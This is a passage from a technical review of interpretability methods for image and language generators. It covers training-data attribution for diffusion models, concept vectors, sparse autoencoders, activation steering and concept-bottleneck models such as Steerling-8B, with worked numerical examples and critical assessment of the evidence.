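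In the test with random halves of the data, NDA's rank correlation for generated pictures was 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.14 on CelebA. D-TRAK's was higher, while similarity between CLIP embeddings reached only 0.02 and 0.03. Zhao and colleagues also removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images for each of 60 generated pictures, retrained the model and generated the pictures again from the same seed. On both datasets they tried, removing the images NDA scored highest changed the pixels more than removing D-TRAK's, but removing D-TRAK's changed the CLIP embeddings slightly more. One dataset had only 5,000 images, so each removal took out a fifth of it.

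NDA gives the same result for every model trained on the same images, so it cannot detect when one model ignored a group of images or relied on them unusually heavily. The researchers call the result a principled guess at how the data might have influenced a picture.

### Removing images and generating again

Counterfactual retraining works surprisingly well for images because of seed consistency. When Liu and colleagues retrained a model without a random set of its training images, it produced nearly the same pictures as before from the same initial noise. If removing a chosen set of images changes a picture much more than removing a random set does, the chosen images probably mattered.

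They used this to compare seven methods on three datasets: CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 (paintings in ten styles) and MS-COCO (captioned photographs of everyday scenes). For each dataset, they trained a model, generated 20 pictures, and used each method to select the top 2% of training images for every picture. They removed all the selected images together, retrained from scratch with the same settings and random seed, and generated the 20 pictures again from the same noise. They repeated the whole procedure with six random seeds.

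Each new picture was compared with the original on four measures of similarity. The AUC in the table is the chance that a picture changes more after a method's removals than a picture does after random removals, so 0.5 means no better than random. Each AUC is averaged over the four measures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
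| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

MUCS, TID and TIDE clearly beat visual similarity on the first two datasets, but their order is less certain. Judging by the standard errors, TID's lead on ArtBench-10 is probably real, while its differences from MUCS on the other two datasets could be due to chance. Three of TID's researchers had also worked on MUCS, and the test follows the one they designed for MUCS.

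On MS-COCO, the specialized methods have a much smaller advantage, and it disappears when the change is measured only with CLIP embeddings, which mostly capture a picture's subject. On that measure, DINO similarity scored 0.811, CLIP similarity 0.799, TID 0.788 and MUCS 0.755. CLIP similarity may have done well partly because the same embeddings both chose the images and measured the change, but this does not explain why DINO did even better. Perhaps removing every photograph that looks like a skateboarding scene is a good way to stop a model from drawing one. The gaps between the top three are no larger than the standard errors, so the safest conclusion is that TID had no advantage on this measure. TID did better than DINO and CLIP similarity on the three other measures, which respond more to layout and visual detail.

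The removals were also very large. The sets chosen for the 20 pictures overlapped, but together they made up 21% to 32% of the training data. Every picture therefore came from a model that had also lost the images chosen for the other 19, which may explain some of the change. Because overlap varied between methods, so did the number of images removed. On ArtBench-10, CLIP similarity removed about 10,300 images, TID about 14,200 and the random control about 16,600. Removing fewer images probably put CLIP at a disadvantage.

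The test provides good evidence that a method can find large groups of images that matter, but very little evidence about any single image. Smaller removals were harder to tell from random ones. On CIFAR-10, TIDE's AUC was 0.784 when 1% of the training images were removed for each generated image, and 0.938 when 5%, or 2,500 images, were removed.

People looking at the results would have had trouble choosing between the methods. For a generated skateboarding scene, for example, all of them ranked skateboarding scenes highest. Liu and colleagues noted that even CLIP and DINO, which use no information about the generator, produced convincing lists. An illustrator who finds her drawings at the top of such a list therefore learns only that they resemble the generated image, which she could see without the list.

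### Which design choices matter

To find out why TID did better than earlier gradient-based methods, Liu and colleagues changed one part of it at a time and repeated the test on CIFAR-10.

| Version of TID | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.835 |
| Target: squared size of the output, as in D-TRAK | 0.814 |
| Target: denoising loss, as in DAS and K-FAC influence | 0.757 |
| Different noise for each image | 0.758 |
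| Gradients not rescaled | 0.783 |
| Curvature estimated as in K-FAC influence | 0.792 |
| Residual restored | 0.832 |
| Residual and leverage restored | 0.838 |

Using the denoising loss as the target reduced TID's performance the most, to about the level of DAS. Restoring the terms that the derivation calls for made no real difference. This makes sense for leverage, which is tiny when one image among 50,000 is removed. At least on this dataset, the choice of target therefore mattered more than the exactness of the approximation.

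Other choices besides the target also mattered. Using different noise for each image did almost as much harm as using the loss as the target, and changing the curvature estimate did more harm than switching to D-TRAK's target. Liu and colleagues did not report standard errors for these variants. The standard error for the original version was 0.027, so the drop of 0.021 with D-TRAK's target may be due to chance.

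### How an image's influence develops

A single score per training image can also hide what each image contributed. In a generated watercolour of a dog, one training image may have supplied the dog and another the style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (October 2026) that attribution should record how the model's response develops over the denoising steps. Their method is called CADT (concept attribution through dynamic trajectories).

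The user names a concept, such as "red", and a reference to compare it with, such as "blue". At each denoising step, CADT runs the model twice on the same noisy image, once with each condition, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. This cancels most of what the two runs share, such as the shape of the object. CADT records the strength of the difference and how its direction changes from one step to the next. These numbers, joined over all the steps, form a response trajectory. CADT computes a trajectory for the generated image and one for every training image, and gives the highest scores to the training images whose trajectories are most like the generated image's. The comparison gives less weight to patterns that most training images share.

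A simple test used a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles. The task was to find the training images behind generated shapes, including red triangles, which were missing from the training data. For queries about shape, 92% of CADT's top ten images had the right shape, and for queries about colour, 94% had the right colour. D-TRAK, which gives only one ranking per picture, did almost perfectly on colour but found the right shape just 1% of the time.

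The researchers also used Concept-TRAK, a gradient-based method that scores training images for one concept, to find 12 pairs of butterfly photographs with nearly equal scores for a generated butterfly. In the pair they examined in detail, the scores came from different denoising steps. Across all 12 pairs, the median distance between the model's internal responses to the two photographs was 0.656, compared with 0.451 when only the noise changed. Photographs with nearly equal scores can therefore produce different internal responses, although this is a small sample from one class.

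The evidence that CADT identifies causes is much weaker. Its main measure is precision, the share of top-ranked images that show the requested concept. A search by label would get a perfect score without using the model. Zhang and colleagues preferred precision to the test with random halves because, if a concept is common, half of the data still contains plenty of examples and the loss hardly changes. This is a fair objection to that test, but precision still does not measure influence.

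In one retraining experiment, removing all the paintings in one style increased the model's denoising error on that style more than on the other, compared with random removal. This shows that training data affects denoising as expected, but CADT did not choose the paintings. In another experiment, removing the images that CADT ranked highest changed the retrained models more than random removal did. Neither experiment regenerated the original pictures, so it remains unclear whether CADT's top images shaped them. The researchers acknowledge that similar internal responses are not the same as an effect of training.

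### From small models to commercial generators

All these removal tests used models small enough for a research group to retrain many times. The networks in Liu and colleagues' comparison had about 100 million parameters and made pictures 32 or 64 pixels wide. The largest dataset had 118,287 images. Outsiders usually have neither the weights nor the training images of commercial generators. Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* that even openly released models are too large to reproduce.

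Aivalis and colleagues proposed comparing descriptions of the images instead. A language model that accepts images describes each one using a fixed vocabulary of properties, such as a garment's material, pattern and silhouette. A program then counts how many properties a training image shares with the generated one. The result is easy to read because it names the shared properties, but it measures resemblance rather than influence. Like NDA, the method also requires a collection of candidate images, and people outside the company that trained the model may not know which images it used.

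A company that owns both the model and the data could do more. Preparing TIDE for MS-COCO took 10 hours on one GPU. If the time grew in proportion to the number of images, a billion images would take about 85,000 GPU-hours, and a bigger network and larger pictures would add to that. A large company could afford this, but to check the answers it would have to retrain the generator without the chosen images, probably several times. Seed consistency might also be weaker. Scarvelis and Solomon cite evidence that diffusion models become more sensitive to changes in their training data the longer they train. If removing random images also changed the pictures, the effect of removing the chosen ones would be harder to detect.

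Fine-tuning a large model on a small collection makes retraining feasible, but attribution limited to that collection can't trace most of what the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings in five styles, then generated pictures of cats and dogs in each style. CADT's top-ranked painting matched the style of 90% of the generated pictures but the animal in only 30%. They suggest this may be because Stable Diffusion had already learned to draw cats and dogs from its original training data, which the search did not cover.

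## Finding concepts inside a trained generator

To check whether the letter to the landlord was stiff because the model treated the request as a legal matter, a researcher first has to find something in the activations that represents legal language.

### Concept vectors

In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known early method of this kind, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), for classifiers. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras, a researcher runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to this linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

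If $a$ is the activation for a photograph of a zebra, and $F(a)$ is the "zebra" score that the rest of the network computes from it, the sensitivity of the score to stripes is

$$\nabla F(a)\cdot v$$

A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive value, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. A direction fitted to meaningless groups of pictures can get a high TCAV score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with many random sets of pictures and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from those of random directions.

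There are simpler ways to get a direction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several of them on language models. One is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept ($H^-$) from the average of texts with it ($H^+$):

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h$$

If legal texts average (4, 1) and other texts average (1, 1), the vector is (3, 0). Its second number is 0 because both groups have the same average there.

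These methods find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, provides an alternative that needs no list of concepts. This method splits the model in two at some layer, learns recurring patterns from the activations there, names each pattern, and estimates how much each contributes to the output.

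### What changes for a generator

With a generator, an attribution target such as the log-probability of the letter can take the place of the class score. The sensitivity then shows whether a small step towards legal language would make this particular letter more probable, but not what the model would have written with a weaker sense of the law. To find that out, researchers intervene. They add a multiple of the vector to the activation and let the model generate again:

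$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. In a language model, the change usually applies at every token, and in an image generator it can be limited to certain denoising steps or parts of the picture.

If $\alpha$ is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the output is ruined. For example, a reply that only repeats the word "hereby" sounds more legal but doesn't explain the letter. AxBench therefore has another language model rate each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

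### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Concepts nobody has listed are hard to find by examining single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP layer, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

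An activation with only two numbers can hold four concepts if legal language is the direction (1, 0), chatty language is (−1, 0), money is (0, 1) and the weather is (0, −1). This works as long as opposite concepts rarely occur together, because a text that was equally legal and chatty would have a first number of zero, like a text that was neither.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without being told what they are. It is a small network, trained separately on the activations of a finished model. In the standard form, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, set out, it first turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $h$, one for each feature in its dictionary, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

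$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

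Suppose the autoencoder has learned the four directions above, uses them in both matrices, and has an encoder bias of −0.1 for every feature and no decoder bias. For the activation $x = (3.1, 2.1)$, the encoder computes 3.0 for legal language, 2.0 for money, −3.2 for chatty language and −2.2 for the weather. ReLU sets the last two to zero, so the activation can be read as "strongly legal, and about money". The reconstruction is $3.0 \times (1, 0) + 2.0 \times (0, 1) = (3.0, 2.0)$. The squared error is 0.02 and the feature activations add up to 5, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ the loss is 0.07.

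Real dictionaries have thousands of features or more. Many current autoencoders drop the second term of the loss and keep only the $k$ largest feature activations, a design known as TopK. Transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP layer from its input, learn a similar dictionary and are more useful for linking features across layers.

To intervene on a feature, a researcher sets its activation to a chosen value, decodes the result and adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write this as

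$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat x(h_{\text{new}}) + (x - \hat x)$$

In the example, setting the legal feature to zero leaves the money component plus the error, which is (0, 2.0) + (0.1, 0.1) = (0.1, 2.1).

Nothing in the loss asks a feature to match a human concept or to affect the output. Researchers have to test for both afterwards.

### How researchers name features

People can't read through examples for tens of thousands of features, so language models name most of them. Researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active, mark the tokens responsible and ask a language model what the passages have in common. For the legal feature, the answer might be "clauses from contracts and statutes".

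One way to test a feature's description is to check whether it predicts the feature's behaviour. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, then had a model use each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new text. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. These low scores were one reason researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders. In a less demanding test, which Wang and colleagues used for DLM-Scope, a judge model is given the description and some unlabelled passages and has to pick out the passages that should activate the feature.

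Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, adapted the procedure to images made by FLUX. They marked in blue the regions where a feature was active and had Google's Gemini describe what the regions shared. Gemini then judged whether individual images fitted the description. Sparse autoencoder features scored better than neurons overall, though a few neurons scored extremely well. The researchers warn that such a test may favour features that respond to simple properties such as colour.

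Both tests depend on a second model that is no easier to understand than the first, and Feldhus and Kopf note that the descriptions are often too broad. The tests also cover only when a feature is active, but explaining an output requires knowing how the feature affects it. A feature that is active on legal texts might mainly make the model more likely to write dates. One can check this by strengthening the feature and seeing whether legal language appears.

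### Concepts in language models

Wang and colleagues extended sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over many denoising steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features for two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and for two ordinary language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Because a diffusion language model takes partly masked text as input, they masked random parts of each training text and collected activations from either the masked positions or the visible ones.

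They then steered the diffusion models by adding a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps. The steering score was the gain in the concept plus 0.3 times the relative reduction in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. In the 23rd layer, Dream scored 0.24 with the dictionary from masked positions, and Qwen scored 0.15. In the 27th, Dream scored 0.38 with the dictionary from visible positions, and Qwen scored −0.02. But in the 14th layer, Qwen scored slightly higher, with 0.14 against 0.11 for the better Dream dictionary. The models and dictionaries also differ in other ways, and Dream was steered at every position on every step. So the results show that features can control a diffusion language model, but not that such models represent concepts more cleanly.

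The features can also be tracked at a masked position before the model fills it with a word. On 800 school maths problems, Dream got 8% right when it filled in positions in random order, and 56% or 59% when it started with the positions it was most confident about. In the confidence-based orders, the strongest features at masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled, while in random order they changed little throughout. Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help design better orders, but they did not intervene on the features to test whether the patterns caused the difference in accuracy.

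A method that needs no separate naming step comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the research paper that accompanied Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The Jacobian lens, as the paper calls it, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. It measures how a small change in an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would change the activations at the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix $J_\ell$. The lens then reads an activation as a ranking of words:

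$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, and norm is the usual rescaling before that step. The top-ranked words are those the activation would make the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts. Averaging identifies a general tendency to mention something, which can be present even if the word never appears in the reply.

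For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant". Swapping only those two amounts changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts with a similar hidden intermediate step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

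Because the method derives the directions from their effects on output words, an effect on what the model reports is partly built in. The spider result is better evidence because the swapped word is not the answer. The researchers also checked that the direction for "spider" was not simply carrying some of the direction for "8", and found that swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers. However, the method only covers concepts that are single tokens, and it did less well in a broader test. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the answer matching the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength. Number swaps did particularly badly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers without using these directions.

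### Concepts in image generators

Researchers intervened on concepts in image generators before diffusion models became common. GAN Dissection, published by Bau and colleagues in 2018, studied generative adversarial networks, which produce a picture in a single pass. The team compared the region where each unit was active with the outlines that a separate vision model drew around trees, doors and other objects. When a unit's region matched the trees, they switched off that unit and similar ones, which often made the trees disappear. Switching on "door" units could add a door to a building but not to the sky, so a unit's effect depended on what else was in the picture.

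Shabalin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion model that can generate a picture in one step. When they didn't rescale the activations, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never became active, because most of the variation in the activations lay in a few dozen directions. Rescaling reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

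Steering with the remaining features often had the effect expected from their names, provided the prompt was already close to the concept. A feature for anime style changed a picture made from "A cartoon" but not one made from "A person". Weakening features was harder than strengthening them and sometimes removed only small details. The researchers suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect if it is unrelated to what the earlier layers have produced. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unimportant, since it might matter for another prompt.

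The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, uses a U-Net, a network whose first blocks shrink the internal picture and whose last blocks enlarge it again. Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several of these blocks and found that one dealt mainly with composition, one with local details, and one with colour, lighting and style. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to add spectacles to the people and animals that SDXL Turbo draws. They used about 1,000 pairs of prompts, with and without spectacles, to learn an edit that changes activations along a few directions instead of one. For a photo of Simba, the Disney lion cub, the edit worked in the shrinking blocks. For the film pirate Jack Sparrow, it worked best in the enlarging blocks, but the score for how well the picture matched its prompt fell from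 0.32 to 0.25. Some of the other prompts remained difficult.

In diffusion models, unlike adversarial networks, a concept may matter at one denoising step and not at another. Shabalin and colleagues found that activations in FLUX grew about tenfold over the steps, so a dictionary fitted to one step may work poorly at another. They trained only on activations from pure noise. TIDE, a sparse autoencoder for diffusion transformers published in 2025, instead takes the denoising step into account when it encodes an activation.

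In 2025, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi used sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion to study when different aspects of a picture are settled. Even before the first denoising step was complete, they could predict the finished picture's composition surprisingly well from the positions of the active features. Interventions in the early steps could still change the composition. In the middle steps they could change the style but not the composition, and in the last steps they could change only fine texture. Shabalin and colleagues steered FLUX during only the first five of seven steps, because steering at every step left visible flaws.

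A concept-based explanation of a picture has to include when each concept was active. If a "watercolour" feature becomes active only near the end of generation, it may explain the texture of the paper but not why a dog is on the left.

### Concepts that are present but unused

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a clear example of a concept that a model represented but did not always use. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages without naming the language. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked high in the Jacobian lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text or spot a sentence in another language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued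 the text in fluent Spanish and spotted the foreign sentence.

So the same readable concept was a cause of the answer in two tasks and had little or no effect in the other two. The model must have had some other record of the language to continue the text in Spanish. An investigator who only read the lens would have given the same explanation in all four tasks and been wrong in half of them. Intervening solves this problem only for the output being tested, so evidence that a legal concept shaped one letter does not show that it shaped the next.

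### Different dictionaries and missing pieces

The dictionary itself can also change between training runs, which is a more awkward problem. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In one test on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. For example, one dictionary might divide legal language into "contracts" and "court cases", while another divides it into "statutes" and "formal tone".

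Neither division has to be wrong. If weakening "contracts" makes the letter friendlier, that result stands even if a second dictionary has no such feature. But the difference between dictionaries makes it risky to say that the model has a concept of contracts, or that it lacks a concept because no feature matches it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Repeating an analysis with a second dictionary would at least show which conclusions depend on the first.

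Every sparse autoencoder also leaves out part of the activation. Adding this error back during an intervention keeps the model working normally, but the error may contribute to the output in ways that no feature accounts for. Researchers often report how much of the variance the features recover, such as 90%, but the small remainder may still matter. In the Jacobian lens experiments, the part of a concept's representation along the word directions made up only 6% to 7% of its variance. Yet swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

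Running the model on the reconstruction alone is a better check, because it shows how much the missing part matters to the predictions. In ordinary language models, the predictions usually get worse. Wang and colleagues found that using the reconstruction in the early layers of diffusion language models could improve them. They present this as a strength, and it may mean that the autoencoder removes noise. But an explanation should describe the original model, and a reconstruction that improves the predictions has still changed the model's behaviour.

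### Comparisons with simpler methods

The most damaging results for sparse autoencoders came from AxBench. Wu and colleagues chose 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models and tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and steer the model towards it. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short examples written or labelled with the help of language models. To make detection harder, some test passages used a related word in a different sense. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from descriptions of their own features.

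That last point also suggests a defence of the features. A feature with a wrong description scores badly for failing to produce something it never represented, while a supervised method learns whatever the description says. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore replaced the automatic descriptions. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma and matched each feature to the tag, such as "baseball", that best fitted the posts in which it was often active. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

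With these changes, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the rating for whether the concept appeared at all. This corrects AxBench, but the two tests differ. AxBench starts with a concept and requires a feature for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept those that matched a tag well. Some of the gain came from choosing better features rather than naming them better, because the chosen features beat randomly chosen ones even under their old names. The study shows that a dictionary contains some reliable features, but not that it has one for every concept an investigator might care about.

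A second defence is that steering is the wrong test for an explanation. Prompting a model to mention baseball shows that it can, but does not explain why an earlier reply mentioned baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage, which makes it a poor product but a useful experiment. This is a good answer to the result on prompting, but not to the one on detection, where difference in means, which also uses the model's activations, did better. Someone who already suspects that legal language made the letter stiff should probably collect a few dozen legal and ordinary letters and compute a concept vector. A sparse autoencoder is more useful to someone without a suspicion, because it might turn up a feature for threats or customer complaints that nobody would have thought to test.

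## Generators built to pass through named concepts

Researchers use concept vectors and sparse autoencoders to look for concepts such as "legal language" in a model trained without predefined concepts. Engineers can instead choose the concepts first and train the model so that its computation passes through them. The layer that holds these concepts is called a concept bottleneck.

### From classifiers to generators

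Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classifiers in 2020. One part of the network turns the input $x$ into a list of concept values $c$, and a second part predicts the label $y$ from that list alone:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

A bird classifier might first estimate whether the wings are black and the beak is long, then use those estimates to predict the species. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species, and it penalizes mistakes in either. If the second step is a weighted sum, the explanation is the list of its terms. With weights of 3 for black wings and 1 for a long beak, concept values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a species a score of 2.7 + 0.2 = 2.9. A user who can see that the wings are brown can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the score to 0.2.

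A short list of concepts may be enough for a classifier to identify a bird's species, but a generator also has to draw details the classifier can ignore, such as the branch the bird is sitting on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an input as produced by labelled concepts and "nuisances", meaning everything that has no label. If 20 yes-or-no concepts were a generator's only source of information, it could make at most $2^{20}$ different pictures, or about a million. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) gives the size of a generator's output space as the reason for including an unknown part alongside the known concepts.

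Ismail and colleagues had added such a part in their concept bottleneck generative models, also published in 2024. These have a second, unnamed channel $u$:

$$x \rightarrow (c, u) \rightarrow y$$

The network can use $u$ for the branch, but it could also use it for the colour of the wings, and then editing the wing concept might do nothing. An extra penalty therefore pushes the vectors in the unnamed channel towards right angles with those of the named concepts. This helps, but it does not guarantee that the two channels carry different information. Suppose the named vector is (1, 0) for black wings and (−1, 0) for other wings, and the unnamed vector is (0, 1) for black wings and (0, −1) for other wings. The two vectors are always at right angles, yet either one is enough to tell whether the wings are black.

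Building a concept layer in from the start requires training a new generator. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) presents a method for images that needs less training because it inserts a small autoencoder with a concept layer into a generator that is already trained. The layer has a pair of values for each yes-or-no property, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", and a user can adjust these values to change the image.

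### A library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, uses far more concepts than earlier models of this kind. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and described it in full in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, where all the results are the company's own. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens one 64-token block at a time.

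To train it, Guide Labs needed concept labels for about 1.5 trillion tokens of text. A language model read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags for them. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" were in the same group, then discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, and about 80 describe tone. A smaller model then applied these labels to the 1.5 trillion tokens.

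Each label records that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not which words express it. During training, Steerling-8B estimates a value $k_t$ for the concept at each masked token $t$ and combines these values into the probability that at least one of the tokens expresses it:

$$1 - \prod_t (1-k_t)$$

Values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 otherwise.

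Guide Labs also tested whether the concepts make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed words that are unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people saw only these lists and tried to name each concept. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 concepts from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names taken from related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

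These results suggest that the names fit the labelled text, at least for a small sample of the library. But the participants saw nothing from inside Steerling-8B, so the study cannot show that the model's own vector for "contract law" represents contract law. To check the vectors, Guide Labs listed the tokens each one makes most probable and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which suggests a reasonable fit.

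### Splitting a logit into concepts

At each position, the transformer layers produce a final vector $h$, which an ordinary language model converts directly into logits. Steerling-8B first rewrites $h$ as a sum:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the vector the model has learned for it. The second sum represents about 100,000 unnamed concepts in the same way, which the model learned without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what the two sums leave out. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each position.

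The step from $h$ to the logits is linear, so each logit splits in the same way. If $W_y$ is the output vector for token $y$, then

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

As an invented example, suppose that the letter to the landlord has reached a point where the next word could be "pursuant" or "under", and that $h$ is (2.0, 0.9). "Contract law" has the vector (1.5, 0) and a strength of 0.8, so it supplies (1.2, 0). "Formal tone" has the vector (0.5, 1.0) and a strength of 0.5, so it supplies (0.25, 0.5). This leaves a remainder of (0.55, 0.4) for the unnamed concepts and the residual. With output vectors of (2, 1) for "pursuant" and (2, 0.5) for "under", the logits split as follows:

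| Source | "pursuant" | "under" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| Formal tone | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Remainder | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | 4.90 | 4.45 | 0.45 |

Steerling-8B ranks concepts by adding up their contributions to the logits of the tokens it wrote in a passage. The top-ranked concept may have had little effect on the choice of words, because a concept can contribute equally to the tokens that weren't chosen. For example, "contract law" accounts for almost half of the logit for "pursuant", but it contributes just as much to the logit for "under", so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

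The split is exact only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. If "contract law" had a random vector, $\varepsilon$ would change to compensate and the logit for "pursuant" would still be 4.90. One could split the final vector of any ordinary language model this way. Steerling-8B differs because Guide Labs trained it to rely on the concepts, partly by randomly dropping the residual and penalizing overlap between the named and unnamed channels.

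Guide Labs measures this reliance by adding up the absolute values of the three parts of each logit and calculating the share that does not come from the residual. The share was 88% for the base model and 89% after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Both figures include the unnamed concepts, so a model with 80% of its logits from named concepts and 8% from unnamed ones would get the same score as a model with those figures reversed, though a reader would learn far more from the first.

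### Three views of one passage

For any passage it generates, Steerling-8B can show which prompt tokens mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training passages are similar. For the landlord letter, it might highlight "deposit" in the prompt, rank "contract law" as the top concept, and list web pages about tenancy disputes.

The prompt scores come from integrated gradients, with the embedding of the mask token as the baseline. Most language models have no natural way to represent a missing word, but masked positions appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training, so the baseline is an input it was trained on. This partly solves the problem that edited prompts are unlike ordinary text. It is doubtful that the whole path from the baseline to the real token consists of states the model was trained on, as Guide Labs argues, because a vector halfway between the mask and "deposit" does not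 represent any token.

The concept ranking adds up the contributions described above, while the third view searches an index of about 11 billion training passages. The system averages the model's internal vectors over the passage, a small network converts the result into the index's format, and a search returns the nearest training passages. In a test on passages taken from the index itself, the top ten results included the original passage 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the index did little harm, but not that searching with a generated passage finds the text the model learned from.

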